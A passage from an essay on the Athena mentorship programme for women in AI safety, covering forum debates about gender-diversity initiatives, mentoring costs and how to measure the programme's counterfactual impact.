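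One anonymous commenter, who said she was a woman, wrote that the long criticisms of Athena would discourage her from starting a project in AI safety or EA. The critic replied that weak evidence deserves criticism on any topic, and that nobody had disputed the criticisms themselves. The woman later deactivated her account, which another reader took as a sign that the field needed initiatives like Athena. The deactivation is weak evidence for that, since the critic's comments now appear without a name too. Another commenter said that people on both sides of such debates tend to see themselves as the persecuted minority.

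### Whether the benefits justify the cost

A small field has limited money and even less time from experienced mentors. Athena's first round had 12 mentors and 13 fellows, according to its founder's later funding request on the website Manifund. Weekly one-hour meetings over two months add up to roughly 100 hours of mentoring in total, not counting the retreat. The mentors could have spent those hours on their own research or on other newcomers.

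Larks had complained a year earlier that people in EA were avoiding this comparison. Bakker and Bos began their account of the Rotterdam session by assuming that gender diversity was worth striving for. They left that question out of the discussion and linked to earlier posts on the subject. Larks replied that two of those posts had argued their case badly, and that some of the suggestions Bakker and Bos reported, such as adopting patriarchy as a cause for EA to work on, were major changes. Larks argued that nobody could judge them without asking how large the benefits and costs of closing the gap were and whether the proposals were cost-effective. Larks was open to the work being worthwhile but wanted someone to make the case.

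Bakker and Bos answered that they had been short of time and that the suggestions came from their participants. Other commenters defended the approach, pointing out, for example, that people on the forum often discuss what to do if AI arrives soon without first proving that it will. One of them then conceded part of Larks's point. Many other discussions cover when AI will arrive, this commenter said, but hardly any weighed the costs and benefits of specific steps towards gender balance, so excluding that question here left people with nowhere to discuss it. The concession seems right. A post that only gathers ideas can reasonably take its aim for granted, but someone has to weigh the costs and benefits of those ideas before anyone funds them.

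Athena has produced some of the information this would require. Short, its founder, told critics that the results would speak for themselves, and a commenter asked her to say in advance what would count as success or failure. When she sought money for a second round in 2024, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked how much difference the first had made, since fellows who went on to MATS might have got in anyway. Short replied that she hadn't asked participants that directly. The closest question she had asked was whether they believed Athena would give them advantages in entering the field that they couldn't find elsewhere. Ten said yes, one said "to some extent", and one said that the programme was good but so were other fellowships. These answers are encouraging, but they reflect what participants expected, not what later happened to them.

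Whether the programme is worth its cost depends largely on the difference Nanda asked about. If Athena raised each fellow's chance of a career in AI safety by 10 percentage points, a round of 13 would add about 1.3 researchers to the field, compared with 6.5 if it raised the chance by 50 points. *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)* advertised a later ten-week round. After a few more rounds, Athena could compare the careers of its fellows with those of women who narrowly missed a place.
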